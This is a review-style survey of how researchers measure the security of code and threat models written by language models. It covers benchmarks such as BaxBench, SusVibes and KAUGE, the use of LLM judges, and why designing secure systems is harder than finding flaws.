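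An expert's answer key can also be incomplete. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with four human baselines, representing both novices and experts. The tools did particularly badly on expert-level threats, though this result depends partly on the automated text matching used to decide when two threats are the same.

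*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used two applications with known weaknesses instead of an expert answer key. An expert counted a weakness as covered if any threat a tool listed described it or the condition that made it exploitable. On a deliberately insecure banking application, the paper's own tool, which uses GPT-5, covered 54 of 63 weaknesses in one configuration and 52 in another, while Microsoft's threat-modelling tool covered 35. On the other application, Microsoft's tool missed the weakness involving the altered record number.

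This method tests whether a threat model anticipates real problems, so it is a better measure than documentation quality. But Adamov and colleagues did not deduct points for extra threats, arguing that a system has no fixed maximum number of valid ones. A tool can therefore raise its score by writing more, and merging the two configurations' reports brought the total to 58.

### Language models as graders

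Siddiq and colleagues had to read 234 threat models and 108 project parts, which helps explain why grading with a language model is appealing. Such judges have known biases. *AutoSec-RAN* lists preferences for longer answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own output. The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a finding that model judges are more lenient than people. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier work on judging code that results also vary with the judge, the task format and the prompt wording.

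A judge can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) therefore recommends comparing every judge with human labels on a sample and reporting a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa. Several recent studies have made comparisons with people:

- In *SecRespond* (2026), a security expert and three model judges graded work on responding to break-ins, at 60 checkpoints. Their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.94, and the models were slightly stricter than the expert.
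- *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) had a judge decide whether an audit finding matched a known vulnerability. It agreed with two doctoral students in security on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected the other two.
- For *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 chose the better of two answers to open-ended security questions. It agreed with experts 80% of the time, and over 90% when it had reference documents that experts had selected.

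Correcting for chance lowers the last two figures. With two possible answers, random guessing would agree with the experts about half the time, so 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6 and 90% to roughly 0.8.

These judges had defined checkpoints, a known vulnerability or only two answers to compare, help that a grader of the clinic's design might not have. None of them had to notice that a new design lacked a control nobody had listed.

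*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to design work. Its system generates descriptions of threats, trees of attack steps and remedies for seven applications, and a panel of language models scores them on 16 dimensions. To counter leniency, a verifier can lower scores but not raise them. Experts could review the results. The models' pairwise agreement was 0.93 on the graded scales, and their kappa was 0.78 when they judged whether attack steps matched catalogued techniques. These figures measure only agreement among the models, which would be just as high if they all overlooked the same missing control.

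### A judge that looks for a named defence

For the KAUGE framework in *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a judge for a narrower question. Given working code and a specific attack, it checks whether the code implements a recognised defence. The defences come from published secure-coding rules, and a formula combines them into alternatives.

For example, the clinic might protect its passwords against a thief who copies the database by leaving login to a tested outside service (S). Or it might combine slow hashing (H) with a different random value mixed into each password (R). The formula would be

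$$D = S \lor (H \land R)$$

The code passes if it has S, or both H and R. Slow hashing alone gets no credit. This rule allows more than one good design, unlike a simple list of required items.

Two models, GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, proposed the sets of practices that would stop each attack. The same models then checked the code for each practice. GPT-5-nano also settled disagreements at both stages, so it effectively had a second vote. This process produced 176 formulas with an average of three relevant practices each.

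Patir and colleagues checked 100 examples from each stage against a human annotator's judgement. The annotator confirmed that 87% of the sampled formulas contained at least one sufficient defence. The annotator agreed with 79.8% of the judge's reports that a practice was present in the code, and the judge found 88.8% of the practices that the annotator found. Either of the judge's two models alone did worse on both measures. The two models disagreed on 19.5% of their labels (kappa 0.588). The judge's labels are accurate enough for studying patterns across many programs, but not for certifying an individual program.

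Some mismatches come from the formulas themselves. One program checked where the final path led and so blocked an attempt to reach files outside a permitted folder. The formula didn't include that defence, so the judge marked the program as non-compliant.

The opposite error is more dangerous. In another task, an attacker could add false instructions for the browser by putting line breaks into a value that the server copied into its reply. The program checked only that the value was valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding, which allows line breaks. The attack still worked, but the judge gave the program credit for validating input.

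## Testing a finished system by attacking it

A defence passes an exploit test only if it stops the attack, but these tests take a lot of work to write. If each model chooses its own pages and field names, each program needs a new attack. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by fixing the interface in advance and leaving everything behind it to the model. In each task, the model writes a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server and handles its data.

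### One login service from start to finish

One BaxBench scenario is a service where people register and log in, as they would on the clinic's site. The model receives a specification in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing the addresses a server responds to (its endpoints), the fields in each request and the possible replies. A login request to this service has two fields, email and password. The task also specifies a framework, such as the Python toolkit FastAPI. The basic prompt contains no security requirements, so the model decides how to store the passwords.

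The model writes the whole backend, and the benchmark starts it in an isolated container. The benchmark first runs functional tests, which register two users with simple passwords such as "pass1" and check that both can log in.

BaxBench's exploits send requests through the same endpoints as any user. They can also inspect the server's files, database, and memory and processor use to check whether an attack had an effect. The exploits include SQL injection and a check for passwords stored as plain text. A program counts as correct and secure if it passes every functional test and no exploit succeeds.

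The tests use only the interface, so the same tests work in any programming language. BaxBench combines 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks in six languages, which makes 392 tasks. The scenarios are small, averaging about two endpoints each, so the clinic's site would be much larger than any of them.

In February 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working programs for 62% of the tasks, and exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs each model wrote. Later models do better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) gives a published rate of 56.1% for programs that are both correct and secure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves for *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (2026). In their run, 81% of the programs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet worked and 60% both worked and resisted the exploits, so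 exploits succeeded against about a quarter of the working programs.

Part of that improvement comes from Von Arx and colleagues leaving out attacks that exhaust the server's resources, because they found many of them spurious. Farinha kept such attacks and ran Claude Opus 4.5 once on each scenario in FastAPI. Of the 28 programs, 26 worked and 17 of those resisted every exploit, so about a third of the working programs were insecure. That failure rate is still clearly below half, though both figures describe models that are now a year old.

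### From test results to a score

A model may write a safe login service on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next, so a careful test generates several programs for each task. Suppose that a model writes n programs, of which c work, and s both work and resist the exploit tests. Someone then picks k of the n at random. The chance that at least one works is func@k, and the chance that at least one both works and resists attack is func-sec@k:

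$$\text{func@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{func-sec@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction in each formula is the chance that all k picks are failures. A benchmark calculates both numbers for every task and averages each across all tasks. When k is 1, the formulas reduce to c/n and s/n.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, follow 32 models across successive releases with two further measures, which they take from an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues. The functionality-security gap is the difference between the two chances. The conditional vulnerability rate (CVR) is the share of working programs that an attack breaks:

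$$\text{gap@}k = \text{func@}k - \text{func-sec@}k \qquad\qquad \text{CVR} = \frac{c-s}{c}$$

If a model writes 100 login services and 80 work, including 60 that also resist attack, then func@1 is 0.80, func-sec@1 is 0.60, and the gap between them is 0.20. Of the 80 working services, 20 are vulnerable, so the conditional vulnerability rate is 20/80, or 0.25.

A model can have a small gap because few of its programs work in the first place. Suppose that only 20 of a weaker model's 100 programs work, and 5 of those resist attack. Its gap is 0.15, which looks better than the stronger model's 0.20, but attacks break three quarters of its working programs. That fraction is the conditional rate, and it is the more useful measure for someone who already has a working program.

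Allowing more attempts also shrinks the gap, sometimes misleadingly. With five attempts, the first model's func@5 is above 0.999 and its func-sec@5 is about 0.991. But the clinic benefits only if somebody can tell which of the five programs is secure. The clinic's manager can check that patients can log in and would probably take the first version that works, which is still vulnerable a quarter of the time. Single-attempt scores are therefore closer to what an ordinary user gets.

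The names of these measures vary between papers. BaxBench's pass@1 and sec_pass@1 correspond to func@1 and func-sec@1. Some papers use FuncPass and SecPass, but SecPass can mean passing both the functional and security tests or passing the security tests alone.

### What a pass is worth

Passing only the security tests means little, because a login service that rejects every request is useless but very hard to break into. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out that an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. In *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore attack only programs that work. If a program fails the functional tests, they return the error messages to the model and let it try again, up to three times by default.

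Without such a rule, a program that never starts can look secure. Farinha found two such cases in DualGauge, a benchmark of short Python tasks where a language model judges the test results. In both, the code hadn't run, but the judge read it and passed it on every security test.

A sound exploit that succeeds against a working program proves that the program has a weakness, but a failed exploit rules out only that attack. On the clinic's site, a test that tries to open another patient's record on the main page would miss the flaw if only the print view lacked an ownership check. The share of working programs that pass the security tests is therefore an upper bound on the share that are secure. This bound may be fairly loose in BaxBench, since each scenario has between one and four security tests and the whole benchmark covers 13 types of weakness.

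Errors in the tests can also lower the combined score. Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 security requirements drawn from his own manual, and the resulting login service rejected any request with an undeclared field. BaxBench's functional test reuses the registration data when it logs in, so its request contains the user's name as well as the email and password. The service therefore rejected valid users and failed the test. One of the exploits logs in the same way and ended without a result. Other programs failed because they required passwords of at least eight characters, or would not start when given the benchmark's 11-character secret.

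Farinha had an interest in blaming the tests, because he wanted to show that his requirements, which made programs stricter, were helpful. But von Arx and colleagues, who had no such interest, also found two incorrect functional tests and two ambiguous specifications in BaxBench. Farinha also says that no program can pass the security tests in two of the scenarios. If he is right, no model can score above 26 out of 28, or about 93%.

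### Reading the code or running it

Researchers could avoid writing exploits by using static analysis, which takes little effort and works on thousands of programs at once, but it can miss many weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study in which Siddiq and Santos, who developed SecurityEval, examined code that GitHub's Copilot had written for their prompts. Manual inspection found the targeted weakness in 74% of the samples, but CodeQL, a widely used analysis tool, found it in only 18%, so anyone relying on the tool would have concluded that most of the code was fine.

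Static analysis also raises false alarms. Von Arx and colleagues note that its accuracy depends heavily on the language and framework, because someone has to write rules for each. Using it to compare BaxBench's 14 frameworks would therefore partly measure how good the tool's rules were for each. Many of the tools are paid services that change over time, which makes results hard for other researchers to repeat.

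Running the program avoids these problems only if the tests observe what it does. Wu and colleagues started from an existing collection of vulnerabilities in which many of the tests searched the source text, so a program could pass some of the security tests by containing the right comments. Their security experts rewrote the tests, then pasted the lines of the correct repair into the vulnerable code as comments. The new tests had to reject that version.

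Some weaknesses are hard to demonstrate by attack. A program that protects data with an outdated cipher behaves normally, and breaking the cipher might take longer than any test can run. For weak cryptography, passwords written into the code and some leaks of information, Chen and colleagues take a majority vote among an odd number of model judges. This has the uncertainties of grading by judge, but they use it only for weaknesses that an exploit can't demonstrate.

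### Letting models write the attacks

Writing a BaxBench scenario by hand takes an expert about three hours. Published scenarios may also end up in the training data of later models, and they become too easy as models improve. Von Arx and colleagues built AutoBaxBuilder to produce new scenarios automatically. GPT-5 invents a backend and writes its specification, and then GPT-5 and three other models write sample programs for it.

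GPT-5 then writes functional tests. When a program fails one, either the program or the test could be wrong. GPT-5 first repairs the programs using their error logs, without seeing the tests, so that it doesn't adapt a correct program to a faulty test. It then compares the results across all the programs before deciding whether to change the test or the code.

The exploits go through a similar check. GPT-5 lists the weaknesses the backend might have and writes an attack for each. It then makes a second version of a sample program, repairing the weakness if the original is vulnerable and introducing one if the original is safe. It works from a description of the weakness, without seeing the exploit. The system keeps an exploit only if it breaks the vulnerable version and fails against the safe one.

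To evaluate the system's tests, von Arx and colleagues had it write new ones for BaxBench's own 28 scenarios, then ran these and the experts' tests on the same programs. The new functional tests agreed with the experts' on 80.9% of the programs. The new exploits marked more than twice as many programs as insecure as the experts' did. The researchers checked all 71 new exploits by hand and found only one unsound. In 11 scenarios, the new exploits tested for the same weakness more thoroughly than the experts' had, and in six they covered additional types of weakness. For a service that converts ZIP files to text, for example, BaxBench checks only whether an attacker can reach files outside the permitted folder, while the new exploits also try to run commands on the server.

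If 70 of the 71 exploits are sound, many programs that passed BaxBench were vulnerable. But among the 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the new exploits missed 164 that the experts' exploits had broken. This was mostly because the new exploits didn't check for plain-text passwords, a basic flaw in anything like the clinic's site. The auditors often disagreed about whether the exploits covered enough, so nobody can say with much confidence how many weaknesses both sets miss.

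Von Arx and colleagues then generated 40 new scenarios, called AutoBaxBench. Each cost less than $4 and took about two hours of computing and 15 minutes of human checking. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote programs that worked on 83% of the tasks, about as often as on BaxBench, but only 36% both worked and resisted attack. To check whether GPT-5 and the models used with it had produced tasks that favoured themselves, the researchers built another 40 scenarios with different models. The rankings were very similar, with a correlation above 0.9.

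The scenarios come in three levels of difficulty, which *RiskyPy* (2026) criticises for reflecting the number of endpoints rather than what models find hard. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, wrote working code for only about 5% of the "Easy" tasks. Claude's results support the criticism. It scored 36% on Easy, 40% on Medium and 25% on Hard, so a service with one endpoint was no easier to secure than one with three.

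### Adding a feature to an existing project

Developers more often extend an existing system than start a new one. The clinic might already have a website and ask a coding agent to add a page for test results. The agent has to find out how the site identifies its users and which rules every page must follow.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes to test this. They began with more than 20,000 code changes that repaired known vulnerabilities, and kept those that were in Python projects and came with new tests. For each one, they went back to the version before the repair and had an agent delete the vulnerable feature. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature, working from the vulnerable code so that the request couldn't reveal the repair.

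The project's older tests (the functional tests) check whether the new feature works, and the tests added with the repair (the security tests) check whether the old weakness has returned. Zhao and colleagues ran both sets on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail both sets, the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass everything. People also reviewed the security tests and rewrote those that could be passed only by coding the repair in one way. This produced 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the average solution changes 175 lines.

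One task is to write the function that checks a password in Django, a popular web framework. For an account with no usable password, the secure version performs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that worked but returned immediately for such accounts. An attacker could time the responses to learn which user names exist, which on a clinic's site would reveal who is a patient.

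Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent programs. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, an open-source program, completed the most tasks (57%), but only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests. Gemini 3 Pro had the best combined score, 12.9%, in the same program. Zhao and colleagues conclude that users who accept working code would be left with a vulnerability around 80% of the time. That conclusion is too general, because every task involves a feature that a human programmer had already got wrong. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary requests, such as changing the clinic's opening hours.

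Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, has extended the benchmark and tests newer models on it. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1, in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 87.2% of the tasks and passed both sets of tests on 37.4%. Endor Labs' *GPT 6 Astra on Codex* gives 82.1% and 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company left out some tasks whose security tests were too strict, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones, but that alone probably doesn't explain the improvement from about 12% to 37%.

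One of the tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved securely comes from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The original developers had served the error log without a login check, so anyone on the network could read it. The agent could hardly have found this danger from the request alone, but it read the project's code for serving files, noticed that files served this way skipped the login check, and built a page that required a login.

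Another problem with public projects is that the repaired code is on the internet, so a model may have seen it in training. BaxBench has this problem to a lesser degree. Compagna removes solutions that an agent apparently remembered or found in the project's history or online. This correction puts Fable 5.1 ahead of Claude Opus 5. The share of tasks on which Opus 5 passed both sets of tests fell from 46.4% to 32.4%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 41.3% to 37.4%. A language model makes the final decision on each suspicious case, so first place depends partly on how well that model can tell remembered or copied solutions from ones the agent worked out itself.

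The tasks in BaxBench and SusVibes contain different weaknesses, so comparing the two benchmarks can't show whether writing new code is safer than extending existing code. Wu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by turning each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks. The agent had to fill in missing functions, rewrite whole files, or rebuild a larger part of the project (about 4,100 lines on average). None of the instructions mentioned security. Six agents attempted all 450 tasks, and the best, running Claude Fable 5, produced working, secure code on 25.1% of them.

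As the amount of code grew, agents completed fewer tasks, but the share of solutions that both worked and resisted attack stayed level or rose from the smallest tasks to the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that existing code leads an agent to recreate the original vulnerable version, while an agent with more freedom chooses its own checks. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Even their largest tasks specify every component that other code uses, which is far more guidance than the clinic's sentence provides.

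The best agent secured the same vulnerability at all three sizes in only 12% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that success at one size rarely carries over to the others, but that seems too pessimistic. If the three results were independent, an agent with a 25% success rate would secure all three less than 2% of the time. At 12%, roughly half of the best agent's secure solutions were for vulnerabilities it secured at every size.

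The table compares single-attempt results from these tests. The last two columns follow from the published rates.

| Test | Model | Works | Works and resists attack | Gap, in points | Working programs that fail the security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, run by von Arx and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 60% | 21 | 26% |
| AutoBaxBench | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% | 36% | 47 | 56% |
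| SusVibes | Gemini 2.5 Pro in SWE-agent | 18.3% | 6.5% | 12 | 64% |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45 | 79% |
| SusVibes, extended by Endor Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 50 | 57% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex | 89.1% | 24.7% | 64 | 72% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the smallest gap in the table because it completed so few tasks. Fable 5.1 has a wider gap than Claude 4 Sonnet, even though a much smaller share of Fable 5.1's working code is vulnerable. Security would appear to have got slightly worse since 2025 if it were judged by the gap alone.

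### Rival teams as attackers

All these benchmarks use attacks that someone wrote before seeing the program. A real attacker can study the clinic's site and look for its developer's mistakes. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes three contests, held in 2015 with a total of 116 teams, in which human programmers faced that kind of attacker.

In the first round, teams built a program from a specification, in any language they liked, and earned points for correct behaviour and speed. One problem was to build a tamper-resistant log of who had entered and left the rooms of a gallery, and another was to build a cash machine and a bank that communicate over a network an attacker controls. The teams then received each other's source code and looked for defects. An attack counted only if it included a test that demonstrated the defect. For each successful attack,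 the attackers gained points and the builders lost points.

In the last round, the builders repaired their programs. If one repair stopped several attacks, the organisers counted those attacks as a single defect and returned some of the lost points. Otherwise, a team could have lost points for the same mistake every time an attack used it. Ruef and colleagues found that the fastest programs were in C or C++, but programs in other statically typed languages, which check the kinds of data in a program before it runs, were less likely to have a security flaw.

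Rival attackers can find weaknesses that the test's designers didn't expect, but they make scores harder to compare. A program may survive because it is secure, or because the strongest attackers spent their time on other programs. BaxBench tests every model's code with the same exploits, so its scores are easier to compare, but it is less likely to find unexpected weaknesses.

Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Security Mistakes Developers Make*, studied 94 programs from the contests and the 866 exploits that teams had submitted against them. They also searched the programs for vulnerabilities themselves, since rival teams might have missed some. Simple coding mistakes were the least common kind of error, appearing in only 21% of the programs, while misunderstandings of security concepts appeared in 78%. For example, a team might choose a weak encryption method, or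 choose a good one but give it a fixed value where it needed a random one.

Other teams left out a defence altogether, especially when the specification only implied that they needed it. For example, a team might encrypt the messages between the cash machine and the bank but overlook that an attacker who can't read a message can still record it and resend it, making the bank repeat a withdrawal. These programmers had some security training and knew that other teams would attack their work, whereas a model given BaxBench's basic prompt isn't warned that its code will be attacked.

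## Why creating a secure system is harder than recognising a flaw

A model that leaves the ownership check out of the clinic's site can often explain, when asked, why the site needs one. People usually give three reasons for this. A designer has to stop every attack, while a reviewer only has to find one that works. A design also involves many decisions, all of which have to be right. Finally, a brief usually describes what the system should do without mentioning security, whereas someone who asks about vulnerabilities has already raised the subject. These differences are real, but the experiments support a narrower claim than "models recognise insecurity better than they avoid it".

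### One attack or all of them

Suppose A is the set of attacks that the clinic's threat model allows. A design d is secure if every one of them fails:

$$\text{secure}(d) \iff \text{for every } a \in A,\ a \text{ fails against } d$$

A reviewer can show that the design is insecure by finding one attack in A that succeeds. If thirty pages of the site handle records and only the print view lacks an ownership check, the reviewer can do this by changing 1041 to 1042 on that page, even though the developer protected the other 29. Anyone can check the result by repeating the request. The developer has no comparable way to show that the design is secure, because a failed attack rules out only that attack.

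The more flaws a system has, the easier the reviewer's job becomes. If there are m flaws and the reviewer has a chance q of spotting each one, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{finds at least one}) = 1-(1-q)^m \qquad\qquad P(\text{finds all}) = q^m$$

A reviewer with a 30% chance of spotting each of a site's five flaws will find at least one of them 83% of the time, but all five only about 0.2% of the time. Such a reviewer can usually show that a site is insecure but is nearly useless for certifying that it is safe.

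For *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues built five web applications with 118 known vulnerabilities and had leading general-purpose models attack them without seeing the code. The models found between 4% and 8% of the vulnerabilities, or roughly five to nine, and between 10% and 19% when they could also use professional testing tools. Finding five vulnerabilities would be enough for most attackers, but an owner who fixed only those five would still have an insecure site. Dahiya and colleagues were promoting their own security models, so they had a reason to make the general-purpose ones look weak.

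### Twenty decisions

The clinic's developer has to choose how to hash passwords, create session tokens, end sessions, check ownership, store keys, and so on. Suppose there are 20 such decisions and the developer gets each one right 97% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the chance of getting them all right is

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

To get the whole design right 97% of the time, the developer would need to get each decision right about 99.85% of the time. This is why a model can do well on a security exam and still build an insecure system nearly half the time.

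Real errors are correlated, so 54% is only an illustration. The share of flawless designs could be as low as 40% if no two of the 20 possible mistakes ever occurred together, since their chances would then add up to 60%, or as high as 97% if all 20 always did. The real share is probably between 54% and 97%, because one misunderstanding tends to cause several mistakes. A developer who never thinks of other patients as attackers will probably leave the ownership check off every page, while one who does may write a single check that all the pages share.

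Models also tend to repeat their errors across attempts. In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) collected programs that 12 models had written for 899 small tasks, plus a smaller set from two leading models and two coding agents. Of the programs that worked, 37% failed a security test. For 86% of the insecure programs, all of the same model's other attempts at the same task and temperature were insecure too. If the flaws had occurred at random, two attempts would both have been insecure only about 14% of the time. A clinic that asked for the site again would therefore probably get the same flaw.

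The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the choice of model explained 6%. This suggests that certain requests reliably lead models to make certain mistakes. These figures don't measure how strongly errors are correlated within one program, so they can't replace the 54%.

Part of the task's influence comes from security tests that enforce rules the prompt never mentions. For one type of weakness, a failure to limit how much memory or other resources a user can consume (CWE-770), 98% of the tasks test a limit that the model had no way of knowing.

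### Announcing that security is the issue

When a clinic asks for a site where patients can read their own records, the developer starts without any code to inspect or any hint about what sort of problem to look for. A reviewer gets the finished code and a question such as "Is there a vulnerability here?" The reviewer knows from the question what sort of problem to look for, and can search the code for it.

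BASKET provides a small test of how much it helps to tell a model that code is insecure. Siddiq and colleagues showed each model 100 insecure Python programs and asked about them in two ways. One question assumed the code was insecure and asked which vulnerabilities the model could identify. The other asked whether there were any vulnerabilities and, if so, which. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 5.

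| Model and temperature | Told that a flaw exists | Asked whether one exists | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini, 1.0 | 4.90 | 4.08 | −0.82 |
| Llama-3.1, 0.2 | 4.05 | 3.80 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4o-Mini, 0.8 | 4.23 | 4.02 | −0.21 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, 0.8 | 4.30 | 4.13 | −0.17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, 0.2 | 4.33 | 4.21 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o-Mini, 0.2 | 4.17 | 4.10 | −0.07 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.2 | 3.87 | 3.85 | −0.02 |
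| Llama-3.1, 0.8 | 3.87 | 3.91 | +0.04 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.8 | 3.68 | 3.80 | +0.12 |

Only GPT-5-Mini did much worse without the hint, losing 0.82 points. The scores in the other eight rows fell by an average of 0.09, although two of them rose.

It is also unclear what the 0.82 points consist of. An answer that named the right weakness and its CWE number earned a 4, and a comprehensive one earned a 5. An average of 4.08 could mean that GPT-5-Mini nearly always found the flaw but wrote less about it, or that it got full marks on 77 programs and missed the flaw completely in the other 23.

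When Siddiq and colleagues asked GPT-5-Mini to repair code, it scored 4.09 without a hint, 4.37 when told that some flaw existed, and 4.09 again when told exactly which flaw the code had. The specific hint should have helped at least as much as the vague one, so the vague hint's effect is hard to interpret. The vague hint may have encouraged the model to look for several problems, which the graders rewarded, or the grading may have been noisy.

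Even without the hint, the question mentions vulnerabilities, so it reveals much more than the clinic's brief does. The experiment therefore probably understates the difference between reviewing and building. But all 100 programs were insecure, so a model that had become more likely to call any program insecure would also have scored better.

Other research suggests that this happens. In an example from *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a model misses a vulnerability in code supposedly written by a principal security engineer, but finds it when the supposed author is a junior developer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, who added such details to code and tested eight models. They concluded that the details mainly changed how readily a model called code vulnerable, and had less effect on how well it told vulnerable code from safe code.

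### Models shown their own flaws

A more direct way to compare writing with reviewing is to have a model review its own insecure code. Blain and Noiseux (2026) did this in *Broken by Default*, using flaws they had proved mathematically. Their company's tool, COBALT, looks for suspicious code and then tries to find an input that triggers the flaw, using Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions.

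A typical flaw occurs when a C program reserves memory for n whole numbers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2³². If n is 2³⁰ + 1, then

$$4n = 2^{32} + 4 \equiv 4 \pmod{2^{32}}$$

The program reserves four bytes and then tries to store more than a billion numbers there, overwriting other data. The input that Z3 finds shows that the code can fail.

Blain and Noiseux's review experiment used 250 programs that five models had written for 50 prompts. Z3 had proved a flaw in 90 of them. One review timed out, and the models identified 70 of the other 89 programs as vulnerable (78.7%). Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own flawed programs, while GPT-4o recognised 12 of its 18. Most of the proved flaws were in C code, so the experiment mainly covers implementation bugs and gives little information about missing ownership checks.

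Blain and Noiseux contrast the 78.7% review score with the 55.8% of programs in which COBALT found a vulnerability. The 55.8% comes from a later and larger experiment with 500 prompts and seven models. On the prompts used for the review, the share was 64.8%. Neither share is comparable with the review score, because both measure how often a program is vulnerable, while the review score measures how often a model recognises that a vulnerable program is vulnerable. The useful result is that in 70 cases, a model wrote vulnerable code and later called that same code vulnerable.

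Blain and Noiseux did not measure false alarms, because they showed the models only vulnerable programs. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. They could have used the 88 of 250 programs in which COBALT found nothing wrong as a comparison group, though a clean result from one tool doesn't prove that a program is safe. They also don't say whether a model had to name the flaw that Z3 had proved or could get credit for reporting something else.

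Experiments that include safe code show whether a detector can distinguish it from vulnerable code. In *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026), a detector that combines several model agents flagged 82 of 100 vulnerable samples, but also 86 of 102 samples in which developers had fixed the vulnerability. The detector couldn't tell the two versions apart, which often differed by a single validation call.

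Dahiya and colleagues got better results with individual functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified 92% of the vulnerable functions but also wrongly flagged 43% of the safe ones. The six general-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the safe functions. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from 2026, review other models' programs. At a setting that flagged 12% of the secure programs, it flagged only 21% of the insecure ones.

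| Experiment and reviewer | Flawed code flagged | Safe code flagged | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blain and Noiseux, five models on their own code | 79% | Not measured | Unknown |
| *Recall Without Discrimination*, combined agents | 82% | 84% | −2 |
| Dahiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% | 49 |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | 21% | 12% | 9 |

The last column is zero for a reviewer who guesses, however often that reviewer says "vulnerable". By this measure, Sonnet does better than guessing, but its warnings would still be hard to use. Suppose the clinic's site has 200 functions and 10 are vulnerable. At Sonnet's rates, the clinic would get about 9 correct warnings and 82 false ones.

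Safe code often looks unsafe because the defence is elsewhere in the codebase. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that model-based detectors frequently overlook code that makes user input harmless before it reaches a dangerous operation. On the clinic's site, a reviewer might see a page with no ownership check and miss the shared component that checks every request first.

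A model can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), 30.3% of the correct verdicts by ten models came with incorrect reasoning. When the models were given both a vulnerable piece of code and its repaired version, they reasoned correctly about both in fewer than 30% of their responses.

There is some evidence that models can tell their own secure programs from their insecure ones. Rahman and colleagues had 11 open models score their own attempts at a task, using an indirect measure of how much a security reviewer would want to change the code. When the attempts included both secure and insecure programs, picking the one with the best score gave a secure program 67.5% of the time, compared with 54% for a random pick. So the results of Blain and Noiseux probably reflect some real recognition, though how much is unknown.

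### From knowing the rule to writing the code

A model might recognise a flaw in finished code but not know the general rule that would have prevented it. Patir and colleagues designed KAUGE to separate what models know about secure coding from what they do when they write programs.

The knowledge part of the test is based on 456 rules. Of these, 218 came from OWASP and the rest from the CERT standards for C and C++, which Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute publishes. A language model turned the rules into questions and another model checked them, which left 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions cover what a rule requires, why breaking it causes harm, how to follow it and when it applies. One question is why a server returned another user's profile without a permission check. The correct answer is a missing authorization check, and the wrong one is unsanitised input.

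A human annotator examined 100 questions and found 98% of them well formed and 93% of the reference answers correct. About 16% of the questions didn't test exactly the intended rule, often because they mixed it with a related one.

Patir and colleagues then gave the same models two sets of programming tasks. CWEval has 119 small tasks in five languages, each with functional and security tests, and BaxBench has 392 backend tasks. Each model attempted each task once. In the table, SafeCoder and PurpCodeRL are versions of Qwen2.5-14B with further security training. The last row shows results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini working as a coding agent with access to files and a command line.

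| System | Knowledge score | CWEval, works | CWEval, works and resists attack | BaxBench, works | BaxBench, works and resists attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.6 | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| SafeCoder | 90.3 | 65.5% | 40.3% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
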